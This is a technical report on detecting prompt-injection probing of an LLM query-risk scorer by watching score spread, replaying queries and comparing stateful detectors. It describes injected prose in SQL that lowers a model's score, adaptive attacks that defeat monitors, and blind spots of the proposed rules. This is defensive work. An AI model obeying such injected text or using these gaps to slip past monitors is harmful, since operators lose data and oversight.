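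Operators can avoid assuming a bell curve by using the replayed scores in their baseline. To set a limit for groups of 12, a program first subtracts each text's median from its replayed scores. It then draws 12 of these differences at random, calculates their standard deviation, and repeats this 10,000 times. The limit is the standard deviation that only 0.1% of the draws exceed. The program repeats the process for each group size and score band.

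For the scorer with occasional 30-point drops, this gives a limit of 11.7 points, compared with 5.1 from the chi-square formula. The suspect pattern's standard deviation of 19.6 exceeds both limits. A harmless group with one low score has a standard deviation of 8.7, which exceeds only the chi-square limit, so it no longer causes an alert. However, the monitor also misses an attacker who lowers a single score by 30 points, because that looks exactly like the scorer's usual noise.

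Random draws from many texts represent a pattern with many different texts. But if a group is one text that an application sends repeatedly, the program should take each draw from replays of a single text, because some texts produce noisier scores than others.

Limits set from replays don't account for harmless differences between queries. For patterns whose queries normally differ in risk, operators can instead set limits from past groups of live scores for the same pattern or similar ones. As with the replay baseline, they should first read the queries in the groups with the most widely spread scores and exclude any attacks.

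A limit based on too few groups can be badly wrong. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores of four models that label text as harmful or harmless. For each model, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless text, recorded the highest value of its statistic in each stream, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those values. About 3% of harmless streams should then have caused a false alarm, but the measured rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%.

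The small number of streams could explain much of that variation, although Leong did not test this. The 97th percentile of 50 values lies between the second- and third-highest. If operators use the second-highest as their limit, the actual false positive rate has a 90% chance of being between about 0.7% and 9%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 harmless groups with no false alarms.

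A monitor that checks a group after every new score gives that group many chances to exceed the limit. If each check has a 0.1% false positive rate, eleven checks can produce a false alarm in up to 1.1% of harmless groups. Recording the highest value that each harmless group reaches, and setting the limit from those values, accounts for all the checks together.

The harmless queries also have to resemble live traffic. When Leong switched from one source of harmless text to a mixture that included code, creative writing and conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Using the mixture to reset the limit reduced the rate to 2.6%. Similarly, a limit based on one application's routine deletions may not suit a gateway that also serves analysts and coding agents.

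### The replay test

A group can exceed its limit because the scorer is noisy, because the queries' texts affect the score, or for both reasons. To help separate these causes, the monitor replays the group, scoring each stored text *r* times (for example, five) under the same settings. It leaves out the original scores because it selected the group for having unusual ones.

The monitor then calculates the variance of each text's replayed scores and the average score for each text. If *v* is the variance of those averages, then:

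scorer noise = average of the variances within texts

effect of the text = *v* − scorer noise / *r*

These are estimates of the two parts of the total variance that the earlier formula separated. The subtraction is necessary because the averages of five noisy scores differ slightly even if the texts have no effect. If the subtraction gives a negative estimate, the monitor treats it as zero.

The invented results below come from patterns with four texts, each replayed five times.

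| Result | Average score of each text | Scorer noise | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text is always low | 63, 62, 61, 19 | 2.5 | 462 |
| All texts have scattered scores | 65, 55, 60, 61 | 122 | 0 |
| One text has scattered scores | 63, 62, 61, 45 | 143 | 44 |
| All texts have steady, similar scores | 63, 62, 61, 62 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

If one query always scores low, scorer noise doesn't explain it. Either the query is less dangerous than the others or something in its text causes the model to score it too low. To tell which, an analyst has to compare the four queries and the number of rows each would affect.

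If all the texts have scattered scores, the scorer is probably unreliable for this whole pattern, and the original spread is weak evidence of an attack. An analyst should still read a few of the queries in case every copy contains an injection that works only some of the time.

Averaging can hide the fact that only one text has scattered scores. In the third row, the first three texts each have a variance of 2.5, while the fourth received scores of 62, 18, 64, 20 and 61 and has a variance of 565. The scorer noise of 143 is the average of these four variances. The F-test, a standard test of whether texts differ, divides *r* × *v* by scorer noise. Here the ratio is about 2.5, below the usual 5% limit of 3.2, so the test would find no significant difference between the texts.

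The monitor should therefore also check the variance of each text's scores separately. If one text's scores are scattered and the others' are steady, an analyst has to read that text, because the cause could be either an injection that works only some of the time or an honest query whose danger is unclear.

If all the replays are steady and similar, the original spread has disappeared. It may have come from a different model version, a fallback provider, or a rare jump in one score. But steady replays don't prove that a query is harmless. If an injection works on 5% of attempts, there is a 77% chance that it will fail in all five replays, and by then the original query has already run.

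The F-test also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, which a permutation test does not require. A program shuffles the replayed scores among the texts, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. If the real ratio is larger than almost all the ratios from shuffled scores, the texts probably affect the score.

Yagubyan made a similar comparison with two OpenAI models that scored the same answers 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance, and variation between repeated scores for 44.7%. Scores for one question typically varied by about 0.6 points, or nearly 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Noise would make up a smaller share of the variance if the answers differed more in quality, but a single score per text may still be a poor measure of small differences between texts.

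As with the baseline, replaying more texts is usually more useful than replaying a few texts many times. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) analyzes simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three models. The estimated variance between models was 0.077, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136 because there were only three models. An estimate of the variation between three or four queries would be similarly uncertain, however many times the monitor replayed each one.

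More replays also can't correct for a change in the scorer. Messing points out that averaging repeated runs reduces random variation, but it reduces the effects of model and temperature only when the runs use different models and temperatures.

### How many alerts are real

A gateway may handle thousands of patterns a day, so even a small false positive rate can produce many alerts. If 5% of harmless groups exceed the limit, a gateway with 10,000 active patterns gets about 500 false alerts a day. At a rate of 0.1%, it gets about 10.

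Now suppose the gateway has one real attack a day and the monitor catches 95% of attacks. At the 0.1% rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9%

If there is only one attack a month, the share of alerts that are real falls to about 0.3%. With one attack a day, operators would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one harmless group in 10,000, for half of the alerts to be real.

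Ignoring how rare attacks are when judging an alert is an example of the base-rate fallacy. The security researcher Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of attackers who misuse a computer's built-in tools, repeats his example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test finds every case but also flags 1% of healthy people, only about 1% of people who test positive have the disease.

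The researchers in that study also got far more false positives from their detector than they had expected. They warned that adjusting a model to remove more of them could make it miss real attacks, and preferred to have analysts sort through the extra alerts. That is practical for 10 alerts a day but hardly for 500. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. For a query gateway, the acceptable rate depends on the number of patterns, the number of attacks and the time staff have to review alerts.

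A replay test can increase the share of alerts that are real without raising the original limit. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones. The gateway then has about one false alert and 0.86 real ones per day, so about 46% of the remaining alerts are real. If each alert involves 12 texts and five replays per text, testing 11 alerts takes 660 calls to the model, while testing all 10,000 patterns in the same way would take 600,000.

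The 90% figures are illustrative. Replay removes false alerts that come from scorer noise, but a harmless query that really is less dangerous than the others will keep its low score. Replay will therefore help less on a gateway where most false alerts come from differences in risk.

Running several tests on each group also adds false alerts. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest fix, divides the allowed false positive rate by the number of tests. With three tests and a total allowance of 0.1%, each test gets about 0.033%. Leong notes that this works even if the tests depend on each other, whereas the slightly less strict Šidák correction requires them to be independent. Tests on the same scores aren't independent, so Bonferroni is the safer choice.

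Operators could also apply the correction to all 10,000 patterns and allow only a 5% chance of any false alert in a day. Each group would then need a false positive rate of 0.0005%, and checking such a limit would take about 600,000 harmless groups. Basing the limit on how many alerts staff can investigate is more practical. If they can handle 10 false alerts a day from 10,000 patterns, the limit should correspond to a false positive rate of 0.1%.

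### Starting limits

No published study sets numerical limits for a query scorer. The following rules are a reasonable starting point for a scorer with modest noise and a threshold of 30, until the operators have enough harmless groups to set their own.

| Scores in the group | Alert if |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | The gap is at least 30 points and the scores fall on both sides of the threshold |
| 5 to 19 | The standard deviation exceeds the 99.9% limit for that group size, or the lowest score is at least 30 points below the median |
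| 20 or more | Either rule for groups of 5 to 19 applies to the most recent 20 scores, or a new score is at least 30 points below the pattern's usual median |

The largest gap in the repeated scores from Kim was 25 points, so a 30-point threshold would have caused no false alerts there. But 312 cases are too few to rule out a true false-alert rate of up to about 1%, which could mean up to 100 false alerts a day from 10,000 patterns. Operators should check the threshold against their own replays.

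The lowest-score rule can miss cases where most queries contain a successful injection. If nine copies score 15 and one scores 85, the median is 15 and no score is far below it. But the standard deviation is 22 points, so the other rule would probably catch it.

The rules also miss smaller manipulations, which change the decision only when a score is near the threshold of 30. An attacker who lowers a score from 45 to 25 gets the query approved with a gap of 20 points. Operators could set a lower limit for gaps that cross the threshold, but harmless queries that score close to 30 would then cause more alerts.

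## What tests of related detectors show

No published study appears to have tested Querycop's rule, or any other rule based on the spread in a language model's risk scores. The nearest evidence comes from tests of stateful detectors, which evaluate each query together with earlier similar queries. Researchers have tested these detectors on image classifiers and on traffic to language models. Each detector shares only some features with score-spread monitoring, such as grouping similar queries or pooling evidence across accounts.

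### Similar queries as a sign of attack

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the approach for image classifiers. An attacker searching for a misclassified picture usually submits many slightly altered copies of it, so the detector looks for those copies instead of trying to recognise a harmful picture. It stores each account's recent pictures and measures each new picture's average distance from the *k* most similar stored ones. If that distance is too small, the service closes the account. The researchers set the limit so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate of false alarms.

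A detector that checks each account separately can miss an attacker who uses several accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compares pictures from all accounts. It reduces each picture to a small set of hashes and flags the picture if enough of them match an earlier picture's. The attacks tested typically needed thousands of queries to succeed, and Blacklight detected most of the attacks after two to six queries. When it also rejected every query it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded.

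Blacklight assumes that harmless queries are rarely so similar. That may be true of pictures that people upload, but database applications send the same query pattern all day, so a gateway that used similarity alone would flag most of its busy applications. The gateway needs a second piece of evidence, and the scores might provide it.

*MalProtect* (2023) applied stateful detection to malware classifiers. It describes several indicators that each use the query history to estimate how likely an attack is to be under way. The classifier returns its verdict only if the system detects no attack. To stop a harmful query, a query gateway would also need to check for an attack before returning a result.

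### Adding the behaviour of the scores

Lee and colleagues ran the closest test to score-spread monitoring. Their two-phase detector uses both the similarity of queries and the scores they receive.

The first phase finds similar pictures. The program rounds each picture's pixel values coarsely, picks small sections at random, and counts how many match sections of earlier pictures. A picture with enough matches joins a sequence of similar ones. The researchers made this phase lenient so that it would miss few attacks, and relied on the second phase to remove false alarms.

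The second phase begins once a sequence has at least 15 pictures. The detector takes the label the classifier gave the first picture and lists the classifier's confidence in that label for every picture in the sequence. During an attack, successive confidence values tend to be related, whereas those for harmless pictures of the same scene should vary independently. The detector checks for this relationship with the Ljung–Box test.

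### The Ljung–Box test

The test uses autocorrelation, which measures how closely the values in a series are related to earlier values in the same series. For scores x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the autocorrelation at a distance, or lag, of *k* queries is:

ρ̂ₖ = Σₜ₌ₖ₊₁ⁿ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₋ₖ − x̄) / Σₜ₌₁ⁿ (xₜ − x̄)²

At lag 1, the formula compares each score with the one just before it. The result is positive if high scores tend to follow high scores and low scores tend to follow low ones. Weisstein, in *Ljung-Box Test*, gives the statistic that combines the first *m* lags:

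Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ρ̂ₖ² / (n − k)

If the scores have no autocorrelation, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *m* degrees of freedom. A program can use this distribution to calculate a p-value, the probability of getting a Q at least this large by chance. MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test* recommends setting *m* close to the natural logarithm of the number of scores, which gives about 3 lags for 15 scores.

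The test measures a different property from variance. The first and third rows below reuse the invented 11-score attacks from the discussion of what an attacker can see, and the second row reorders the first row's scores. Each calculation uses two lags.

| Scores in order | Standard deviation | Q | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86, 81, 84, 72, 75, 61, 52, 55, 41, 33, 24 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 0.006 |
| 75, 81, 52, 33, 61, 84, 86, 24, 72, 41, 55 | 21.3 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
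| 86, 83, 88, 85, 84, 87, 82, 86, 85, 84, 19 | 20.0 | 0.003 | Over 0.99 |

All three series have a similar spread, but the Ljung–Box test would flag only the downward drift. This contrast is clear even though the chi-square approximation is rough for so few scores. The attacker in the third row sees only whether each query runs, and succeeds with one very low score. The Ljung–Box test would miss this attacker, but measures of spread would catch them.

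The test can also flag harmless changes. Suppose a pattern scores 85, 84, 86, 85, 84 and 86, and a new model version scores the next six queries 72, 71, 73, 72, 71 and 73. Q is about 11.6, higher than for the drifting attack, because each score is close to its neighbours. As with measures of spread, a monitor should compare only scores from the same model version.

### Results on images

Lee and colleagues tested five attacks on two classifiers, one for tiny pictures from the CIFAR10 collection and one for larger photographs from ImageNet. They placed the first 50 queries of each attack sequence among 7,000 harmless pictures, including 2,000 video stills. The table shows average results for their detector and for Blacklight, which they ran with its default settings and with settings tuned for accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of attack queries detected.

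| Detector | True positive rate, CIFAR10 | False positive rate, CIFAR10 | True positive rate, ImageNet | False positive rate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Blacklight, default | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the video stills. Tuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but made it miss a third of the attack queries on CIFAR10 and nearly half on ImageNet. The two-phase detector avoided this trade-off and, on average, identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR10 and 45 on ImageNet.

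The false positive rate of 0.06 is ambiguous because the paper defines the term in two ways. It could be the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, which would mean it wrongly flagged about 420 of the 7,000 harmless pictures. It could also be the share of flagged queries that are harmless, which would mean it wrongly flagged far fewer.

A second experiment counted whole sequences, which makes its results easier to interpret. For each classifier, the researchers built 100 attack sequences, 100 sequences of unrelated pictures, 100 of one picture with random noise added, and 100 of successive camera stills. The two-phase detector flagged every attack and no harmless sequence. Blacklight with its default settings also flagged every attack, but on CIFAR10 it flagged 97 of the noisy sequences and all 100 of the camera sequences. This is good evidence that, for images, the behaviour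 of the scores can distinguish an attack from harmless repetition.

Even so, 200 harmless sequences of similar pictures are too few to show that the false positive rate is very low. With no false alarms among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 false alerts a day on a gateway with 10,000 active patterns.

The researchers flagged sequences with a p-value below 0.025. With 15 queries per sequence, this threshold caught every attack in their calibration data and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sequences. A threshold of 0.01 eliminated the false alarms but caught only 52% of attacks, and a threshold of 0.005 caught 17%. Longer sequences would help, but an attacker on a query gateway may succeed before sending 15 queries.

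The second phase takes little compute, however, because it uses scores the classifier has already produced. The whole detector processed about 30,000 pictures in 1 minute on CIFAR10 and 2.5 minutes on ImageNet without a graphics processor. A gateway could run the Ljung–Box test on its stored scores with little compute and use replay only for the patterns that the test flags.

### From images to text

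An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same confidence every time, so the image tests had little or no scorer noise. Such noise is mostly independent between queries, so it would weaken the autocorrelation that the Ljung–Box test measures. An attacker who changes whole words may also not produce a gradual trend in the scores.

PRADA, an older detector built to catch people who copy an image classifier by collecting its answers, has performed badly on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested it on written queries. It flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms were almost no help in distinguishing the two groups.

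Scores for text can also fail to reveal an attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examined a monitor that adds up harmfulness scores over the turns of a chat. The monitor raised no alarm for 2,220 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model give answers it should refuse. It caught about 12% of the jailbreaks but also flagged more than one in seven of the other conversations. This method works only if harmfulness scores rise enough once an attack begins, and in most of these attacks they evidently did not. A score-spread monitor relies instead on some of an attacker's attempts failing and getting high scores, but that assumption also needs testing.

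Other researchers have used disagreement between similar texts as a signal, although in their systems the defender writes the variants. *JailGuard* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) alters each incoming prompt in several ways, sends the altered versions to the model, and treats the original prompt as an attack if the responses diverge too much. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) describes a system closer to a risk scorer. Several language models rate a prompt and its rewritten variants from 0 to 10, and the system decides what to do based on how high the scores are and how much they differ between the original and the variants.

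These systems could flag a harmful query that gets a low score on the first attempt, before the attacker has had any failed attempts, if the query's variants score much higher. They need several extra model calls for every prompt, whereas a score-spread monitor uses scores that the gateway already has.

### Pooling suspicion across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested stateful detection on language model traffic, aiming to catch attackers who divide one harmful task among many accounts so that each account's requests look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier paper led by Brown, provided test questions for this kind of misuse and found stateful defences promising.

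The newer monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A language model rates how suspicious the request is, from 0 to 1, using only that conversation.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector, and the monitor assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier conversations from any account.
3. The monitor adds up the *k* highest suspicion scores in the cluster, after removing duplicates.
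4. If the total is high enough, and at least *k* earlier conversations are individually suspicious, a second language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to allow the request.

A very suspicious request can also go straight to the second model. Suppose the first model refuses a request only if it scores at least 0.8, and a cluster is reviewed if its four highest scores total at least 1.5. Four requests from different accounts, each scored 0.4, would all pass individually, but their total of 1.6 would trigger a review. Counting only the highest scores keeps a large cluster of harmless requests from reaching the limit because of its size.

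To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks on cybersecurity exercises among harmless conversations with coding and web agents. They compared it with a standard monitor that used the same language model but judged each conversation alone. The detection rate is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
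|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

With more permissive settings and 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the stateful monitor detected 85% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% of harmless conversations to detect as many attacks. The stateful monitor also acted about 30% earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. These figures count a missed attack at its full length.

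About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the monitor compares each new request with the cluster centres instead of with every earlier conversation. Only the few requests sent to the second model have to wait for it.

The researchers report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't clearly show this, since the gap between the monitors is still about 11 percentage points at the higher traffic level. Both monitors detect fewer attacks at that level, although the settings also differ. Attacks on a real gateway could be much rarer than one query in 100, and refusing even 1.47% of harmless requests would be a heavy burden.

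Pooling high scores could complement a measure of spread. If eleven versions of a deletion score about 85 and the twelfth scores 15, the eleven high scores are a reason to distrust the low one. But the monitor in this study detects repeated suspicion, not disagreement between scores, so eleven deletions correctly scored 85, without any attempt at manipulation, would also add up to a high total.

### Comparing whole windows of traffic

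Liu and colleagues tried to detect model extraction, in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. Their detector compares a window of 1,500 queries with earlier harmless traffic, without judging any query individually. It turns each query into a vector and calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. With incoming vectors *x* and harmless vectors *y*, its square is:

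MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here k is a function that gives higher values for vectors that are closer together, and x′ and y′ are other vectors from the same sets as x and y, respectively. If the two sets come from the same kind of traffic, vectors are about as close across the sets as within them, so the result is near zero. The result grows as the incoming queries become less like the harmless ones.

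The researchers set the alarm limit without examples of attacks. They repeatedly compared samples of harmless traffic with each other and took the 95th percentile of the results. The measured false positive rate was 0.3%, lower than the 5% or so that this limit might suggest. One likely reason is that the detector averages 20 comparisons for each incoming window, so its result varies less than the single comparisons used to set the limit.

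The detector caught 59.0% of attacks when attack queries made up 5% of the window, 93.7% when they made up 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. It needed large windows to work well. In a test on five of the fourteen pairs of attack and harmless data, when attack queries made up 5% of the window, it caught 74.4% of attacks with 1,500 queries per window but only 1.2% with 100.

Judging by these numbers, a dozen probing queries would be hard to find in a busy gateway's total traffic, where they make up 0.8% of a 1,500-query window. Grouping queries by pattern first makes those twelve a much larger share of the data, which is a strong reason to compare scores within patterns.

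The study also measured the damage from attack queries in the supposedly harmless reference traffic:

| Attack queries in the reference traffic | False positive rate | Detection when 5% of the window is attack traffic | Detection when 10% is attack traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 5% of the queries in the reference were attacks, windows with the same proportion of attacks looked normal, and most clean windows looked abnormal. When only 1% were attacks, the detection rate for the most diluted attacks halved but the false positive rate did not rise, so the operators would have had no warning. A baseline of risk scores could become unreliable in a similar way if it included an attacker's queries.

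Harmless users can also look coordinated. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes hundreds of students working on the same problems before a deadline and a company's scripts sending similar prompts from several accounts. A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group will always find one, so it can catch an attack only if the attack stands out more than every harmless group. Similarly, some query pattern on a gateway will always have the widest score spread, so ranking first is not enough to justify an alert.

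### Attackers who adapt

In most of these tests, the attackers did nothing to avoid the detector. When researchers did test adaptive attackers, the results often depended on who designed the test. Chen and colleagues reported that their detector withstood attacks they had designed to bypass it. The following year, Li and colleagues found that persistent attackers succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time. Li and colleagues reported that their own detector, Blacklight, was highly robust, but Lee and colleagues later tested it against two adapted attacks on ImageNet, which succeeded in 35% and 55% of cases. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries against the first phase of Lee and colleagues' own detector. In that experiment, they did not test whether an attacker could also avoid the second phase, which examines the scores.

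Brown and colleagues gave six testers two months to attack successive versions of their monitor. The testers, who could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, made more than 100,000 attacks. In 644 sessions they tried prompt injection against the monitoring model, and the monitor caught 528 of them (82%). It also caught repeated jailbreaks, which it was not designed to find, because the testers reused variations of the same attack across accounts. Ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers changed how the monitor selects its evidence.

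*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) later tested the same kind of monitor and found that it stopped standard search attacks, but that attacks adapted to it could defeat it. The result doesn't transfer directly to an SQL gateway, because fingerprints group queries by structure instead of meaning. However, a score-spread monitor depends just as much on putting an attacker's queries in the same group.

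How much this matters depends on what the attacker knows. Someone who reaches the gateway through a flaw in a web page may not know that a monitor exists, so the results for ordinary attacks are a reasonable guide. An employee who can read the gateway's documentation and see its scores is more like the testers in the study by Brown and colleagues, so operators should rely more on results against attackers who adapt.

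## Alerting, checking and responding

When the scores for a query pattern spread beyond their limit, the cause may be an attack, a noisy scorer or an ordinary difference between the queries. Querycop's runbook has a single alert for all three, with no urgency level. Staff will soon ignore pages if every wide spread triggers one, but if none does, operators may not learn of a deletion until the next morning.

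### Three levels of alert

OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit software-security foundation, recommends planning a response for each kind of detection. The response can range from logging alone to stopping the system, depending on how certain the detection is and how much damage is possible. The levels below are a suggested way to apply this idea to score spread. Neither OWASP nor Querycop prescribes them.

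| Level | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | The spread exceeds the limit for its group size | Record the group and replay it automatically |
| 2. Investigate | The replays show that the text affects the scores | Open a case for an analyst to read the same day |
| 3. Page | Level 2 applies, and either the scores fall on both sides of the auto-approval threshold or a suspect query has run | Contact the engineer on call |

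The two conditions for level 3 usually occur together, but a reviewer may have approved a high-scoring query by hand, perhaps because the model gave a reassuring reason. Or a query may have scored above the threshold at first and below it on replay. That query hasn't run, but it might if the sender submits it again.

In the earlier illustration of a gateway with 10,000 patterns and one attack a day, the monitor raised about 11 alerts a day, and replay cut them to about two. An analyst would need to review only those two. If a query ran after scoring at least 30 points below its pattern's median, someone should read it that day whatever the replays show, because replay can miss an injection that rarely works.

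The monitor should keep one open alert per pattern and update it as new scores arrive. The suspect pattern from the earlier tests exceeds its limit from the fifth score to the twelfth, so a monitor that sent a new alert for each of those scores would send eight alerts.

OWASP says an alert should include an identifier, the time, the source, the severity and the surrounding requests and responses. It also suggests including next steps for the person who responds. For an alert about a spread in scores across similar queries, the most useful additions are the scores in order, the full text of each query with the differences highlighted, the estimated row counts and the outcome of each query.

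### A trial period before any blocking

Cloudflare, a web-security company, sells a detector that scores prompts from 1 to 99, where a low score means a likely injection (the reverse of a risk score). The tuning steps in Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* begin with a rule that only logs prompts, such as those scoring below 40. Staff then read the logged prompts. They lower the threshold if the rule catches harmless prompts and raise it if attacks get through. They switch the rule to blocking only once they trust it.

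A score-spread monitor can start the same way, raising alerts without automatically holding anything. A month is a sensible length for the trial because it includes monthly jobs and, at 10 false alerts a day, would give operators about 300 examples to learn from. Someone still has to answer level 3 alerts during the trial, since a real attack could happen then.

Cloudflare's method relies on some attacks appearing in the logs. Attacks on a query scorer are probably much rarer, so a month of logs can show how often the monitor is wrong about harmless queries but may show nothing about the attacks it misses. To measure missed attacks, engineers can write their own series of probing queries and score them without executing them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends repeating such exercises and keeping destructive tests in isolated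 environments. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 staged attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%, though it may be lower for attackers who use other methods.

### Checking an alert

After a level 3 alert, the engineer should hold further queries with the affected pattern before reading the evidence, which may take half an hour. A hold takes seconds and is easy to undo.

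The next step is to read the full texts side by side. Querycop tells staff to start by fetching the 20 latest audit log entries, but on a busy gateway those may cover only a few seconds. Searching by fingerprint finds the relevant queries even if they were hours apart.

The analyst then looks for natural language inside the SQL, which Querycop treats as a likely sign of injection. Some statements contain prose for good reasons, such as one that saves a customer's complaint, so the analyst checks whether the statement needs the text. The earlier "monthly clean-up" deletion didn't need its text.

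The analyst can test a suspicious phrase by replacing it with a meaningless string and scoring the edited query several times without running it. If the original query averages 15 and the edited query averages 85, the phrase lowered the score. The test works only when the phrase doesn't affect what the query does. For example, replacing a customer's name would change which rows the query deletes, so the edited query might deserve a different score.

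The analyst next checks whether the scorer itself was affected by a new model version, a revised prompt, a fallback provider or failed calls. OWASP recommends logging changes to models, prompts and safeguards as separate events, so the analyst can see whether the first odd score came just after one of them.

The fourth step is to trace the queries to an application, a database user, a network address and, if possible, a person. The analyst should also search for the same sender and similar wording under other patterns. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) warns that responders who check only the known target may let an attack continue elsewhere. The risk is especially high here because a pattern with only one score has no spread and so raises no alert.

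Finally, the analyst lists which variants ran, including any that a reviewer approved, and what each one changed. This list determines how much data someone has to restore.

### The model's explanation as evidence

The model's stated reason is untrusted text, but it can still provide clues. Querycop's runbook lists three warning signs: great length, fragments that look like JSON, and instructions in English.

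Querycop neutralises special characters in the reason before displaying it in Slack or the dashboard, but the audit log stores the text unchanged. Anyone who exports the log to another tool has to add the same protection. An analyst who asks an AI assistant to summarise the log exposes a second model to the attacker's text, so the summary is no more trustworthy than the original reason.

Querycop calls the numeric score, after any override, the authoritative signal. That is reasonable for everyday decisions, but in an investigation of suspected probing the score itself is in doubt, so the analyst has to judge each statement by what it would do to the data.

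### Deciding that an attack has occurred

The runbook tells staff to escalate confirmed probing as a security incident but doesn't define "confirmed". NIST advises organisations to set their criteria for an incident in advance and to take known false positives into account. One workable criterion is that at least two queries in the pattern contain text that has no effect in the database, and that comparison with neutral copies shows this text lowers the score.

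An impatient developer could meet this criterion too. The gateway's operators should contain the problem in the same way, but the consequences for the developer depend on intent. NIST recommends notifying human resources when malicious insider activity has occurred, but doing so would be premature before anyone has asked the developer for an explanation.

When several alerts are open at once, NIST suggests ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on data and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than handling them in order of arrival. A suspect deletion from a table with no backup should therefore be handled before one from a table that a nightly job rebuilds.

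### What Querycop tells operators to do

Querycop's instructions for suspected probing are to lower the auto-approval threshold to 0, look through Slack and other notifications for unusual patterns, and check whether the application that sent the SQL has an injection flaw. If staff confirm the probing, they escalate it.

A threshold of 0 works because no score can be below it. It also gives an outside attacker no feedback, since every version of a destructive query now waits for review. But an employee who can read the scores can still learn from them.

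The setting applies only to queries that the gateway's text parser classes as destructive. According to Querycop, the parser may miss a destructive statement that runs through a stored procedure, a named piece of code kept in the database. Operators can reduce this risk by removing the affected account's permission to call procedures it doesn't need.

The extra review work depends on how many queries the gateway normally approves by itself. If it approves 400 destructive queries a day and each takes a reviewer two minutes, a threshold of 0 adds more than 13 hours of work a day. The threshold is set in each role's policy, so operators can often limit the extra work by changing it only for the role that sent the suspect queries.

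### When the scorer is unavailable or unreliable

If operators no longer trust the scores at all, Querycop's fallback is to disable the model by removing its access key and to set the threshold to 0 for every role. The gateway then relies on its keyword rules and human reviewers.

The documentation is less clear about unplanned outages. It warns that queries "will pass through without AI scoring" when the model is unavailable, but also states that, without AI, the gateway still blocks destructive queries and requires approval. Both can be true if queries skip only the scoring step and unscored destructive queries wait for a person. But Querycop also suggests a threshold of 0 during outages so that people review all destructive queries, which would be unnecessary if those queries always waited for review. Operators can check what happens by disconnecting the model in a test environment and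 sending a deletion.

According to Preloop's *AI-Driven Approvals*, the software can be set to pass a request to a person, approve it or deny it when the model's confidence is too low. By default, it passes the request to a person. A gateway should offer the same choice for failed calls. If a failure led to automatic approval, an attacker could get a request approved by including text that makes the model's reply unreadable.

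### Narrower measures and their costs

Holding only queries that match the affected pattern takes much less reviewer time than reviewing every destructive query. If an application uses the pattern three times an hour, reviewers have three extra queries to check each hour. Querycop's runbook describes no such setting, so operators would have to build it. An attacker can avoid the hold by changing the query's structure, so the hold works best combined with closer review of the account that sent the queries.

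Limiting retries slows an attacker's search for effective wording. MITRE recommends limits for each user, key or device, with short-term rate caps and longer-term quotas. OWASP calculates that an attack of 10,000 interactions takes about a week at one per minute. But a dozen attempts, which would take 12 minutes at that rate, may be enough against a query scorer.

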